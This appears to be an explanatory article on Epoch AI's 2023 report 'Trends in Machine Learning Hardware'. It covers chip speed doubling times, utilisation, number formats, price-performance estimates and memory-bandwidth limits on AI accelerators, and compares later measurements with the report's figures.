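# Epoch's 2023 report "Trends in Machine Learning Hardware" and its use in AI forecasts

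## What the report measured and how to read its growth rates

*Trends in machine learning hardware* surveys how quickly accelerators, the chips that speed up machine learning, have improved. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images, or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos wrote the report for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, which published it on 9 November 2023. The report's best-known result is that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years. It also includes estimates of growth rates for memory, computing per dollar and energy efficiency. It contains no forecast, but AI forecasts use rates of this kind as inputs.

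Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), including Hobbhahn, found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the computation used to train milestone AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. Chips were improving far more slowly. Hobbhahn and colleagues attributed most of the growth to developers using many more chips, and wrote that better hardware had "played a modest role". They tried to measure that role in their 2023 report.

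### FLOP/s as the measure of speed

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies numbers from two tables and adds up the products. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, cites a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of all operations in one encoder layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The individual multiplications and additions are largely independent of one another, so an accelerator can do many thousands of them at once.

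A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals. Multiplying an M-by-K table by a K-by-N table takes 2MNK FLOP on any chip, so a developer can work out on paper how much arithmetic a training run needs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the total for the final training run as the common measure of compute. Dividing that total by a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives a time. This convenience is probably the main reason FLOP/s became the standard measure of a chip.

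### The two sets of chips

Hobbhahn and colleagues used two datasets. The smaller one, which they compiled themselves, holds 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments. The larger one holds 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of which are uncommon in machine learning.

Sevilla and colleagues defined a "notable" system as one that learned from data, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of these criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in results, or deployment in a notable setting. Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward, which were hard to assess this way.

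Each of the 47 chips is on the list because somebody trained a well-known system on it, and Hobbhahn and colleagues found that these chips were consistently among the best hardware available. But speed grew at nearly the same rate in both datasets, so picking popular chips seems to have raised the trend line without changing its slope much.

### The results and how to convert them

The table gives the growth rates that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated for the 47 machine-learning chips. FP32 is the 32-bit floating-point format, long the usual one outside scientific computing. The brackets show the 5th and 95th percentiles of each estimate, and N is the number of chips with data. The yearly growth follows from the doubling time.

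| Quantity | Doubling time in years | Growth per year | Best chip in the data | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP32 | 2.3 [2.1; 2.6] | 35% | Nvidia L40, about 90 trillion FLOP/s | 45 |
| Price-performance in FP32 | 2.1 [1.6; 2.9] | 39% | AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar | 33 |
| Energy efficiency in FP32 | 3.0 [2.7; 3.3] | 26% | Nvidia L40, about 302 billion FLOP/s per watt | 43 |
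| Memory capacity | 4 [3; 6] | 19% | AMD Radeon Instinct MI250X, about 128 GB | 47 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 [3; 5] | 19% | Nvidia H100 SXM, about 3.3 TB per second | 47 |

A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. For 2.3 years, that is 2^(1/2.3) = 1.35, or 35% a year. Dividing 100% by 2.3 gives 43%, which is too high because it ignores compounding. Over ten years, growth of 43% a year would multiply speed by about 36, compared with 20 at the correct rate. Tenfold growth takes 3.32 doublings, or about 7.6 years. The published figure is 7.7, presumably because it was calculated from an unrounded doubling time. Some tables give growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The FP32 trend is 0.13 OOM per year, and 10^0.13 is again 1.35.

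For scale, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

Hobbhahn and colleagues gave no growth rate for several other quantities, citing a lack of data. Only 7 chips in their data had a 32-bit speed for tensor cores, the units on a chip that do only matrix multiplication. Eight had a 16-bit tensor speed, and 10 had a speed for 8-bit integers. Much of the recent gain in speed had come from these newer ways of computing, but the well-measured trend is for the older format. They also gave no rate for the links between chips, although they had data on 45 of them.

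### What the interval covers

If chip speed grows by a constant percentage each year, it forms a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis shows the logarithm of speed. The fitted line is the one that best matches the chips' release dates and log speeds. Its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, and 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the slope is the doubling time in years.

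Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 45 chips at random from the original 45, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and then fitted the line again. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 90% of the resulting doubling times. For FP32 speed, that range is 2.1 to 2.6 years, which means growth of 39% to 31% a year, or 27-fold to 14-fold over a decade. This is a wide range for a forecast, yet it is the narrowest of the speed and price estimates. The interval for price-performance, which is based on 33 chips, is wider.

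Resampling shows how much the estimate depends on which of the listed chips happen to be in the sample. It cannot account for chips that the selection rule left out, or correct an error that all the data share, such as the gap between a chip's specified performance and its performance in real use.

Using a single growth rate also assumes that one trend fits the whole period. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards, so a single line through all the years would have described neither period. They also listed earlier estimates of the doubling time, which ranged from 3.4 months (for 2012 to 2018) to more than two years (for 2018 to 2020). Much of that disagreement came from small samples and from fitting one trend where there were two.

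### Peak performance and utilisation

Every speed in the table above is a peak speed that Hobbhahn and colleagues took from the makers' specification sheets. A peak is often calculated from the chip's design by multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed and by the operations each core can do per clock cycle. Pedersen and colleagues did this calculation for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. It has 132 processor blocks, each block can do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle on its tensor cores, and those cores run at up to 1,830 MHz. The product is 989 trillion FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's published figure. The rest of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and using that clock speed by mistake gives an answer 8% too high.

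The formula assumes that every tensor core is busy in every cycle and that the clock stays at its maximum, but neither is true in practice. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one large multiplication continuously on an H100, limits on power and heat kept the clock between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz, with a mean of 1,352. The lower clock speed alone limits the chip to about 74% of its peak, even without any delays in getting data.

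Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that a workload achieves. Hobbhahn and colleagues gave a range of 20% to 70% for training, and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. Epoch AI had earlier measured 30% to 75% for most network designs. People use utilisation to estimate the compute used in training runs when developers do not disclose it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilisation. They recommended assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other systems, but said they were uncertain about the best value.

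Figures for large runs since then mostly sit in the lower half of the 2023 range:

- *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems, has 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, and 46% for Google's PaLM on 6,144 TPUs.
- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) has 56% for a much smaller set-up of 128 H100 chips.
- Pedersen and colleagues found a mean of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100 chips, and about 20% in a review of several large clusters, where they regard 35% to 50% as healthy.
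- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 21% on Nvidia's B300, falling to 18% once the slow warm-up after restarts counts as well.

The 608 jobs are probably the best guide to ordinary practice because nobody picked them for being well tuned, although they all came from one research group. The published figures for famous models are more likely to overstate typical performance.

Utilisation figures also depend on which operations they include. PaLM's 46% covers only the arithmetic that the model needs. *MLSYSIM* records a figure of 58% when the operations that the chips repeated to save memory are included. Mistakes can cause larger differences. For one job in the sample of Pedersen and colleagues, the reported utilisation was 54%, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The training software had used too large a width for part of the network, so it counted operations that never took place.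 The corrected figure was 18%.

Peak speed and real speed grow at the same rate only if utilisation stays constant, and it may not. Each B300 in the Beam run delivered about 470 trillion FLOP/s, 21% of its peak of 2,250 trillion. The older H100s in *Deep Ignorance* delivered 558 trillion each, from a peak less than half as high. This shows that a whole generation's gain in peak speed can disappear in use. It isn't evidence that the B300 is the slower chip, because the models and set-ups differed.

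### What made the chips faster

In an appendix, Hobbhahn and colleagues looked at the physical changes behind the trend, mostly with data on 42 chips and generally without TPUs. The number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years (interval 2.5 to 3.3), or 27% a year. The number of general-purpose arithmetic units, or cores, doubled every 3.4 years, or 23% a year. The area of silicon grew only slightly. Current lithography machines can print at most 858 mm² in one go, so extra transistors have had to come mainly from packing them more densely. The number of tensor cores showed no trend, and the authors advised against tracking it because each new version does more work.

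At the measured rates, transistor counts grow about 11-fold in ten years, while speed grows about 20-fold. "Trends in Machine Learning Hardware" concluded that transistor numbers alone cannot explain the increase in speed.

They also called clock speed a minor driver. They found no significant change in it for machine-learning chips, and a rise of about four times over two decades of GPUs in general. Calling it minor seems slightly too dismissive, because four times in 15 years is about 10% a year, and combining that with 23% growth in cores gives almost exactly the 35% trend. Growth in cores was clearly the larger part. But if the clock speed of machine-learning chips really didn't change, the remaining 10% a year must have come from more operations per core per cycle, which the appendix doesn't estimate.

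### How the rate held up

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, repeated the estimate for Epoch AI in 16-bit arithmetic and again found a doubling every 2.3 years, or growth of 36% a year. The trend in 32-bit was similar. The collection had grown from the original 47 chips to over 100 when Epoch AI launched it as a public database, and it held over 180 by 19 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI has also loosened its selection rule and now adds chips clearly built for machine learning even if no notable system is known to have trained on them. The rate barely changed, which is decent evidence that it was not an accident of the original 47 chips.

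One reason for caution about the estimate is that the 16-bit column in the list of chips Epoch AI publishes with it seems to mix speeds that include tensor cores with speeds that don't. The H100's entry is 130 trillion FLOP/s, which excludes its tensor cores, while the entry for Nvidia's 2024 B200 is 2,200 trillion, the same as its tensor-core speed. Using tensor-core speeds for the most recent chips in a series makes the fitted slope steeper.

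The FP32 trend may also have broken. The FP32 speed of Nvidia's main data-centre chips went from 67 trillion FLOP/s in 2022 (the H100) to 62 trillion in 2024 (the B200) and 80 trillion in 2025 (Blackwell Ultra). At 35% a year, it should have risen about 2.4 times from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, but it rose only 1.2 times. Between the same two chips, 16-bit speed on tensor cores rose 2.5 times, from 990 trillion to 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. AMD's chips kept gaining in FP32, so the trend has not stopped everywhere, but for Nvidia, the largest seller, FP32 speed no longer tracks what the chips can do for AI.

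Epoch AI has also published other growth rates for what sounds like the same quantity. When it announced the database, it put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that speed per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. Over ten years, growth of 20% a year compounds to a factor of 6, 36% to a factor of 22, and 60% to a factor of 110.

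The highest of these rates, 1.6 times a year, is given without a number format. As a rough check, the best 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chips in the Epoch AI list rose by a factor of about 130 between the P100 in 2016 and Blackwell Ultra in 2025, or 1.7 times a year. So the 1.6 figure probably includes the gains from tensor cores, which the FP32 trend of 2023 leaves out.

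## Number formats and price-performance

Developers now do little of their training in FP32, the format used for the 2023 trend. A chip's listed speed can differ by a factor of 30 between number formats, so a buyer has to choose a format before judging what the chip can do in a real training run. The choice can also change which chip gives the most computing per dollar.

### Why shorter formats are faster

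A circuit needs much more silicon to multiply long numbers than short ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues cited an estimate that a 64-bit multiplier needs about five times the area of a 32-bit one, with a similar ratio between 32 and 16 bits. The gain in speed for a whole chip is smaller. According to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, peak speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves.

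Tensor cores add a separate gain. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia introduced the first tensor cores in 2017, and each could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and add a third in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle larger matrices and more formats.

Hobbhahn and colleagues divided each chip's speed in the newer formats by its FP32 speed and averaged the ratios. The table compares these averages with the H100's figures. The last column shows how many years the FP32 trend would take to produce the average gain.

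| Format on tensor cores | Average gain over FP32 | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | H100 gain over FP32 | Average gain in years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5x | 495 | 7.4x | 5.3 |
| FP16 | 8x | 989 | 14.8x | 6.9 |
| INT8 | 13x | 1,979 | 29.5x | 8.5 |
| INT4 | 18x | none listed | none listed | 9.6 |

TF32 is a 19-bit format from Nvidia. Its tensor cores drop 13 of an FP32 number's 32 bits before multiplying, though the number still takes up 32 bits in memory.

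The H100 column needs one correction to Nvidia's specification sheet, which lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for FP32, 989 trillion for TF32, 1,979 trillion for FP16 and 3,958 trillion for INT8. The last three figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles speed when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so these figures have to be halved. Without the correction, the gain from INT8 over FP32 would appear to be 59x.

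Most of the H100's speedup from FP32 to FP16 comes from its tensor cores. Without them, the chip reaches about 134 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, twice its FP32 speed. The tensor cores multiply that FP16 figure by 7.4.

The averages are less reliable than the H100 figures because they come from the few chips with listed tensor speeds, and Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any chip that was no faster in the shorter format. They called the eightfold gain for FP16 "very speculative" and rounded it up to 10x in their summary.

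### A format change is a one-time gain

A developer who moves from FP32 to FP16 gets the eightfold gain only once. After that, speed grows at the same rate as before, from a higher level. With a doubling time of 2.3 years, a gain of G equals 2.3 × log2(G) years of the FP32 trend, or about 5 to 10 years for the four averages. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote "3-9 years", but the lower end looks like a mistake, because three years of the trend is a gain of only 2.5x, which is smaller than any of their averages.

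Forecasts go wrong when they treat a jump from number formats as part of the growth rate. An eightfold gain spread over ten years is 23% a year, which compounds with growth of 35% to give 66%. Extending the 66% for another decade assumes a second eightfold gain from formats.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares performance in different number formats. Under the 2024 version, performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. As Del Sozzo and colleagues pointed out, this compares the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 trillion in 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2 and the shorter format for a factor of 4. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still includes the gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

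### How quickly developers adopt a format

A faster number format helps training only if models can train in it. In 2023, Hobbhahn and colleagues wrongly described INT4 as common in machine-learning training, though they acknowledged in a footnote that developers did not widely use even INT8 for training. Developers used both formats mainly to run finished models.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined which number formats developers had used to train their models. It used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025, which identified the training format of 272. A check against 194 hand-labelled entries found 8 errors. FP16 and BF16 (a 16-bit format from Google with a wider range but less precision than FP16) each reached half of new models in about three years and became the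 default within five. If 8-bit floating point (FP8) follows that pattern, it could be standard by around 2028.

That projection extrapolates from two earlier transitions to a third. The data also have a gap among the largest models, where early adopters tend to be found, because leading developers have published few training details in recent years. FP8 may therefore be more widely used than the count suggests. Only months later, Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) called FP8 training "now widely adopted", though Nvidia sells the chips that support it.

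### Training in 8 and 4 bits

"FP8 training" usually means that only part of the model's arithmetic is in FP8. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-1T use FP8 for the big weight multiplications but keep higher precision for the core of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others.

Tang and colleagues tested running attention in FP8 as well. In a model with 1.67 billion parameters, a straightforward version raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.42 to 1.90. A corrected calculation brought it back to 1.42. The increase was modest in a model a third of that size, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a small trial. They also cite an actual FP8 speed-up of about 1.7x for single multiplications on the H100's generation of chips, compared with a peak ratio of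 2x. The speed-up for a whole training run is smaller.

Four-bit training is newer and less stable. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so the chip stores a shared scale for each small block of numbers. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

The largest public demonstration of 4-bit training is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. At three points in the run, its researchers switched a copy of the model to BF16, trained it on 74 billion more tokens and compared the losses, which differed by less than 0.4% on average. This is a weaker test than a full BF16 run because each copy started from weights produced by 4-bit training.

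The higher-precision layers seem to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, their best recipe completed one trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16. Their ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so there is reason to distrust short trials here too. Some of the trouble may come from NVFP4 itself, because Huawei's *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports successful training in a different 4-bit format without any of the usual stabilising techniques.

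Training speed-ups so far are well below the peak figures. The peak speed of Nvidia's B200 is about four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured training speed on chips of the same generation. Nvidia's standard software ran 1.5 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, and the fastest 4-bit version of Hu's own code ran twice as fast as BF16. One of the slower recipes finished with a loss 0.9% higher than BF16's, and one of the fastest finished with a loss 2.1% higher. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speed-up of only about 20% for the whole run. On the FP32 trend, a doubling takes 2.3 years and a 20% gain takes about seven months.

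Other developers have been more cautious with 4-bit formats. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes introducing 4-bit weights only after the main training. In the training steps that follow, the software converts these weights back to FP8 before calculating, so the benefit comes when the model runs.

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that most of the easy gains from lower precision appeared to be used up by 2025, with "little or no room to shrink further" below 4 bits. That seems right for chip design. Developers who still train in BF16 can lower precision by one or two more steps, but the evidence above suggests that they would gain perhaps a factor of two in practice.

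Chipmakers can still reallocate chip area from one number format to another. Tang and colleagues list preliminary peak speeds for Nvidia's Rubin chips that are 1.8 times the B200's in BF16 and 3.9 times in FP8. If those figures hold, 16-bit speed will soon understate Nvidia's progress, as FP32 speed already does.

### How the 2023 report priced computation

Hobbhahn and colleagues measured price-performance as the number of operations a chip can do over its working life for each dollar of its price. They adjusted release prices for inflation and assumed a life of two years, or 63 million seconds:

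FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × 63 million ÷ price

AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best price-performance in FP32. It launched in late 2022 at $999 with a listed peak of about 61 trillion FLOP/s, and the formula gives 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The published figure is 4.2 × 10^18, and the inflation adjustment probably explains the difference. Both figures assume that the card runs continuously at peak speed for two years. At 30% utilisation, the published figure falls to about 1.3 × 10^18. Assuming a four-year life instead would double every chip's figure and leave the growth rate unchanged.

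Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, had no release price because customers could only rent them. For these, Hobbhahn and colleagues took Google Cloud's rental prices on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% was profit. Google offered a 37% discount for a one-year commitment, so they reasoned that its normal margin was probably at least that large. If the true margin was 60%, the chip's cost was a third lower than they assumed and its price-performance was 1.5 times as high.

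In INT4, the Radeon loses its lead to Nvidia's RTX 4090, another gaming card, which offers about ten times as many operations per dollar because it has tensor cores that FP32 figures don't include. Hobbhahn and colleagues gave no INT4 speed for the Radeon, so the factor of ten may come from comparing the 4090's INT4 speed with the Radeon's FP32 speed. Since hardly anyone trained in INT4, a 16-bit comparison would have been more useful for choosing a training card.

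"Trends in Machine Learning Hardware" lists several other weaknesses in its price-performance estimates. Large buyers negotiate prices in private. Some cards with good figures lack the fast links or the reliability that a large cluster needs. Data on power, cooling and replacement costs are scarce. FP32 figures also understate the value of specialised chips, which may be part of the reason that machine-learning GPUs appeared to be worse value than other GPUs in the report's data.

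### Why estimates of the growth rate differ

Published growth rates for price-performance run from about 30% to 49% a year. Over ten years, 30% compounds to a factor of 14 and 49% to a factor of 54. The earliest of these estimates came from Epoch AI in 2022. Later ones include those in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) and the paper by Del Sozzo and colleagues, as well as a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that uses sales data.

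| Estimate | Growth per year | Chips | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 33% (40% for machine-learning GPUs) | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 (26 for machine learning) | FP32 | Chip |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2023 | 39% | 33 machine-learning chips | FP32 | Chip or cloud rent, after inflation |
| Rahman, 2024 | 30% | Leading data-centre chips | One format at a time | Chip and share of server, after inflation |
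| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 41% in FP16, 31% in FP32 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Fastest units, including tensor cores | Chip, not adjusted for inflation |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 49% | 24 chips sold in 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | Chip, after inflation |

The two oldest estimates differ less than they appear to. The 2022 analysis also found faster growth for machine-learning GPUs than for GPUs in general, but the difference was not statistically significant. It suggested that the difference might reflect laboratories starting to buy better cards, and recommended a doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year, for the underlying trend.

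Rahman's rate is lower partly because it uses a different price. Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server's other processors, links and casing.

Del Sozzo and colleagues attributed their higher FP16 rate to looking only at Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and to putting ordinary cores and tensor cores in one series, on the grounds that both compete for the same space on the chip. The series fairly describes what buyers got, but it uses FP32 speeds for chips before 2016 and FP16 tensor speeds from 2017, so it includes the one-time gain from changing format. A 15-fold gain like the H100's, spread over 18 years, equals 16% a year, which is more than enough to explain the difference from Rahman's 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also dropped about a third of their GPUs because they could find no price for them.

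Comparisons between two chips can also mislead when they mix number formats. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI put the long-run doubling time at about 2.5 years, but also reported that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, at six times the price. Those figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast, which is true only if its 8-bit speed is compared with the P100's 16-bit speed. With both chips measured in 16-bit, the gain per dollar is about 9x.

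### The 2026 estimate and its weighting

The estimate of 49% a year has an interval of 36% to 66% and answers a different question: how much more performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

with the sums taken over 24 chips. Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores the same in FP16 (989 trillion × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 trillion × 8), so a format that merely doubles speed by halving the bits adds nothing.

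Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, also held the average down, since it took about 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 and offered roughly a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which took about 79% of spending by the end of 2025. So the 49% annual rate, measured over 12 quarters, largely reflects one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Using 49% as a long-run rate would assume that such changes continue at the same pace.

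Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they had mostly not sold the chips to outsiders. Nvidia's prices include its own large margin. This difference makes Google's TPU v6e look 5.9 times as cost-effective as the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, though an outside buyer would probably have to pay more for them. It has only a small effect on the growth rate of price-performance, and may even lower it. Comparing the first and last quarters gives growth of about 46% a year for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, and 40% for all chips.

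Multiplying speed by bit width does not remove every effect of number format. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, at about 200 times the P100's performance. The ratio is about 130 at 16 bits, so the figure of 200 seems to use the GB300's 4-bit speed, which is three times its 8-bit speed instead of the usual two. On that basis, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 1.8 times for the slightly older GB200. At 16 bits it would offer about 1.5 times, so a developer who still trains in BF16 would get less performance per dollar from the GB300 than from the GB200.

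## Memory and links between chips as limits on speed

FLOP per dollar does not account for memory, and the GB300 has about 50% more memory than the GB200. Memory and the links between chips often determine how much of a chip's peak speed a model can use.

### How data reaches the arithmetic units

An arithmetic unit works on numbers in the registers beside it, which are very fast but hold only hundreds of kilobytes. A large model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters) fill many gigabytes of the chip's main memory. To use them, the chip copies them from main memory through intermediate caches into the registers, does the arithmetic and writes the results back. In data-centre chips the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. If a model doesn't fit in HBM, the chip must fetch the rest from the host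 computer's memory or disk, which is far slower.

Copying and calculating can overlap, so a task takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(operations ÷ FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The roofline model shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a task's speed. It compares the task's operations per byte moved with the chip's operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. If the task's ratio is lower than the chip's, memory is the limit. The H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit integer operations and move 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so a task needs about 600 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

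### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a standard design, each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every weight. A model with 70 billion parameters in 8 bits takes up 70 GB, which just fits in the H100's 80 GB. For one user:

- The arithmetic is 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed.
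- Reading the weights takes 70 GB ÷ 3.3 TB per second = 21 milliseconds.

The chip can therefore generate at most 47 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would still generate at most 47 tokens per second.

Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as its H100 but more and faster memory, so comparing the two is close to a test of how much memory limits speed. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 has up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The H200's memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times the H100's, so the extra capacity probably helped as well.

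It helps because a chip can serve many users at once. It reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so the operations per byte rise with the number of users. In the idealised case, the H100 performs as follows:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 47 | 1,400 | 10% |
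| 300 | 47 | 14,100 | 100% |
| 600 | 24 | 14,100 | 100% |

Up to 300 users, extra users cost almost nothing. Beyond that, they slow each other down.

A real H100 would run out of memory long before it reached 300 users. For each user, the chip stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every token. This store is called the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates a cache of 265 MiB for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens with Kimi K2.6, an open model designed to keep its cache small. If the 70-billion-parameter model needed only that much, the H100's spare 10 GB would hold the caches of about 36 users, and the chip would reach about a tenth of its peak speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) criticises the roofline model for leaving out memory capacity, because a lack of memory can keep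 a system well below both its peak speed and its peak bandwidth.

Measurements show the same trade-off between total output and each user's speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from the benchmarking group MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

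### Where the simple test falls short

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. When it processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens together and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Training also handles many tokens at once.

Epoch AI modelled both stages for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Software can overlap the stages by reading new prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise wait for memory. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, arithmetic became the limit at about 870 users per rack. With 25,000-token prompts, it became the limit at only 130 users, because part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length.

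Those figures assume peak performance. When Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, the best fit used 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% looks low partly because it also includes the time spent sending data between chips. The fixed delay is more than five times the 0.9 milliseconds it would take to read all the weights at the rack's peak bandwidth.

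Faster memory doesn't necessarily shorten such delays. According to *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency, the wait before requested data arrives, has not improved. Better software can recover some of the lost speed. SemiAnalysis verified that a program called TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second for each user on a B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack running ordinary software.

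### The memory trends in the 2023 data

According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 4 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, memory grows about 5.5-fold in ten years and speed 20-fold. A chip would then need about 3.6 times as many operations per byte to stay busy, so the break-even point in the example would rise from 300 users to nearly 1,100. This gap is called the memory wall, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expected it to become an increasingly critical bottleneck.

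The size of the gap is uncertain. The interval for bandwidth's doubling time, 3 to 5 years, corresponds to 4-fold to 10-fold growth over a decade. Even 10-fold growth is below the 14-fold growth at the low end of the estimate for speed. In the larger set of general GPUs, memory capacity doubled every 3.0 years and bandwidth every 3.6, also more slowly than speed.

FP32 speeds probably understate how far memory had fallen behind by 2023. The H100 does about 20 operations per byte of bandwidth in FP32, compared with 600 in INT8 on its tensor cores. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested that shorter formats might ease the memory limit, and an 8-bit number takes only a quarter as many bytes as a 32-bit one. But this offsets only part of the gain in speed, and the H100 still has to do about seven times as many operations for each number it reads in INT8 as in FP32.

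### Splitting a model across chips

Many models are too large for one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs about 1,053 GB of memory in 16-bit format, including overhead, according to Wing VC, while a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. NVIDIA (2023) estimated that it takes 20 GPUs to hold one copy of GPT-4's parameters. Training takes more memory because the chips also store gradients (the corrections to the weights) and intermediate results.

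Developers combine three ways of dividing the work among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips split each layer and combine their partial results at every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and passes its output to the next chip. In data parallelism, copies of the whole model process different examples and then average their gradients. Tensor parallelism usually needs the fastest links, because the next layer cannot start until the chips have exchanged their results.

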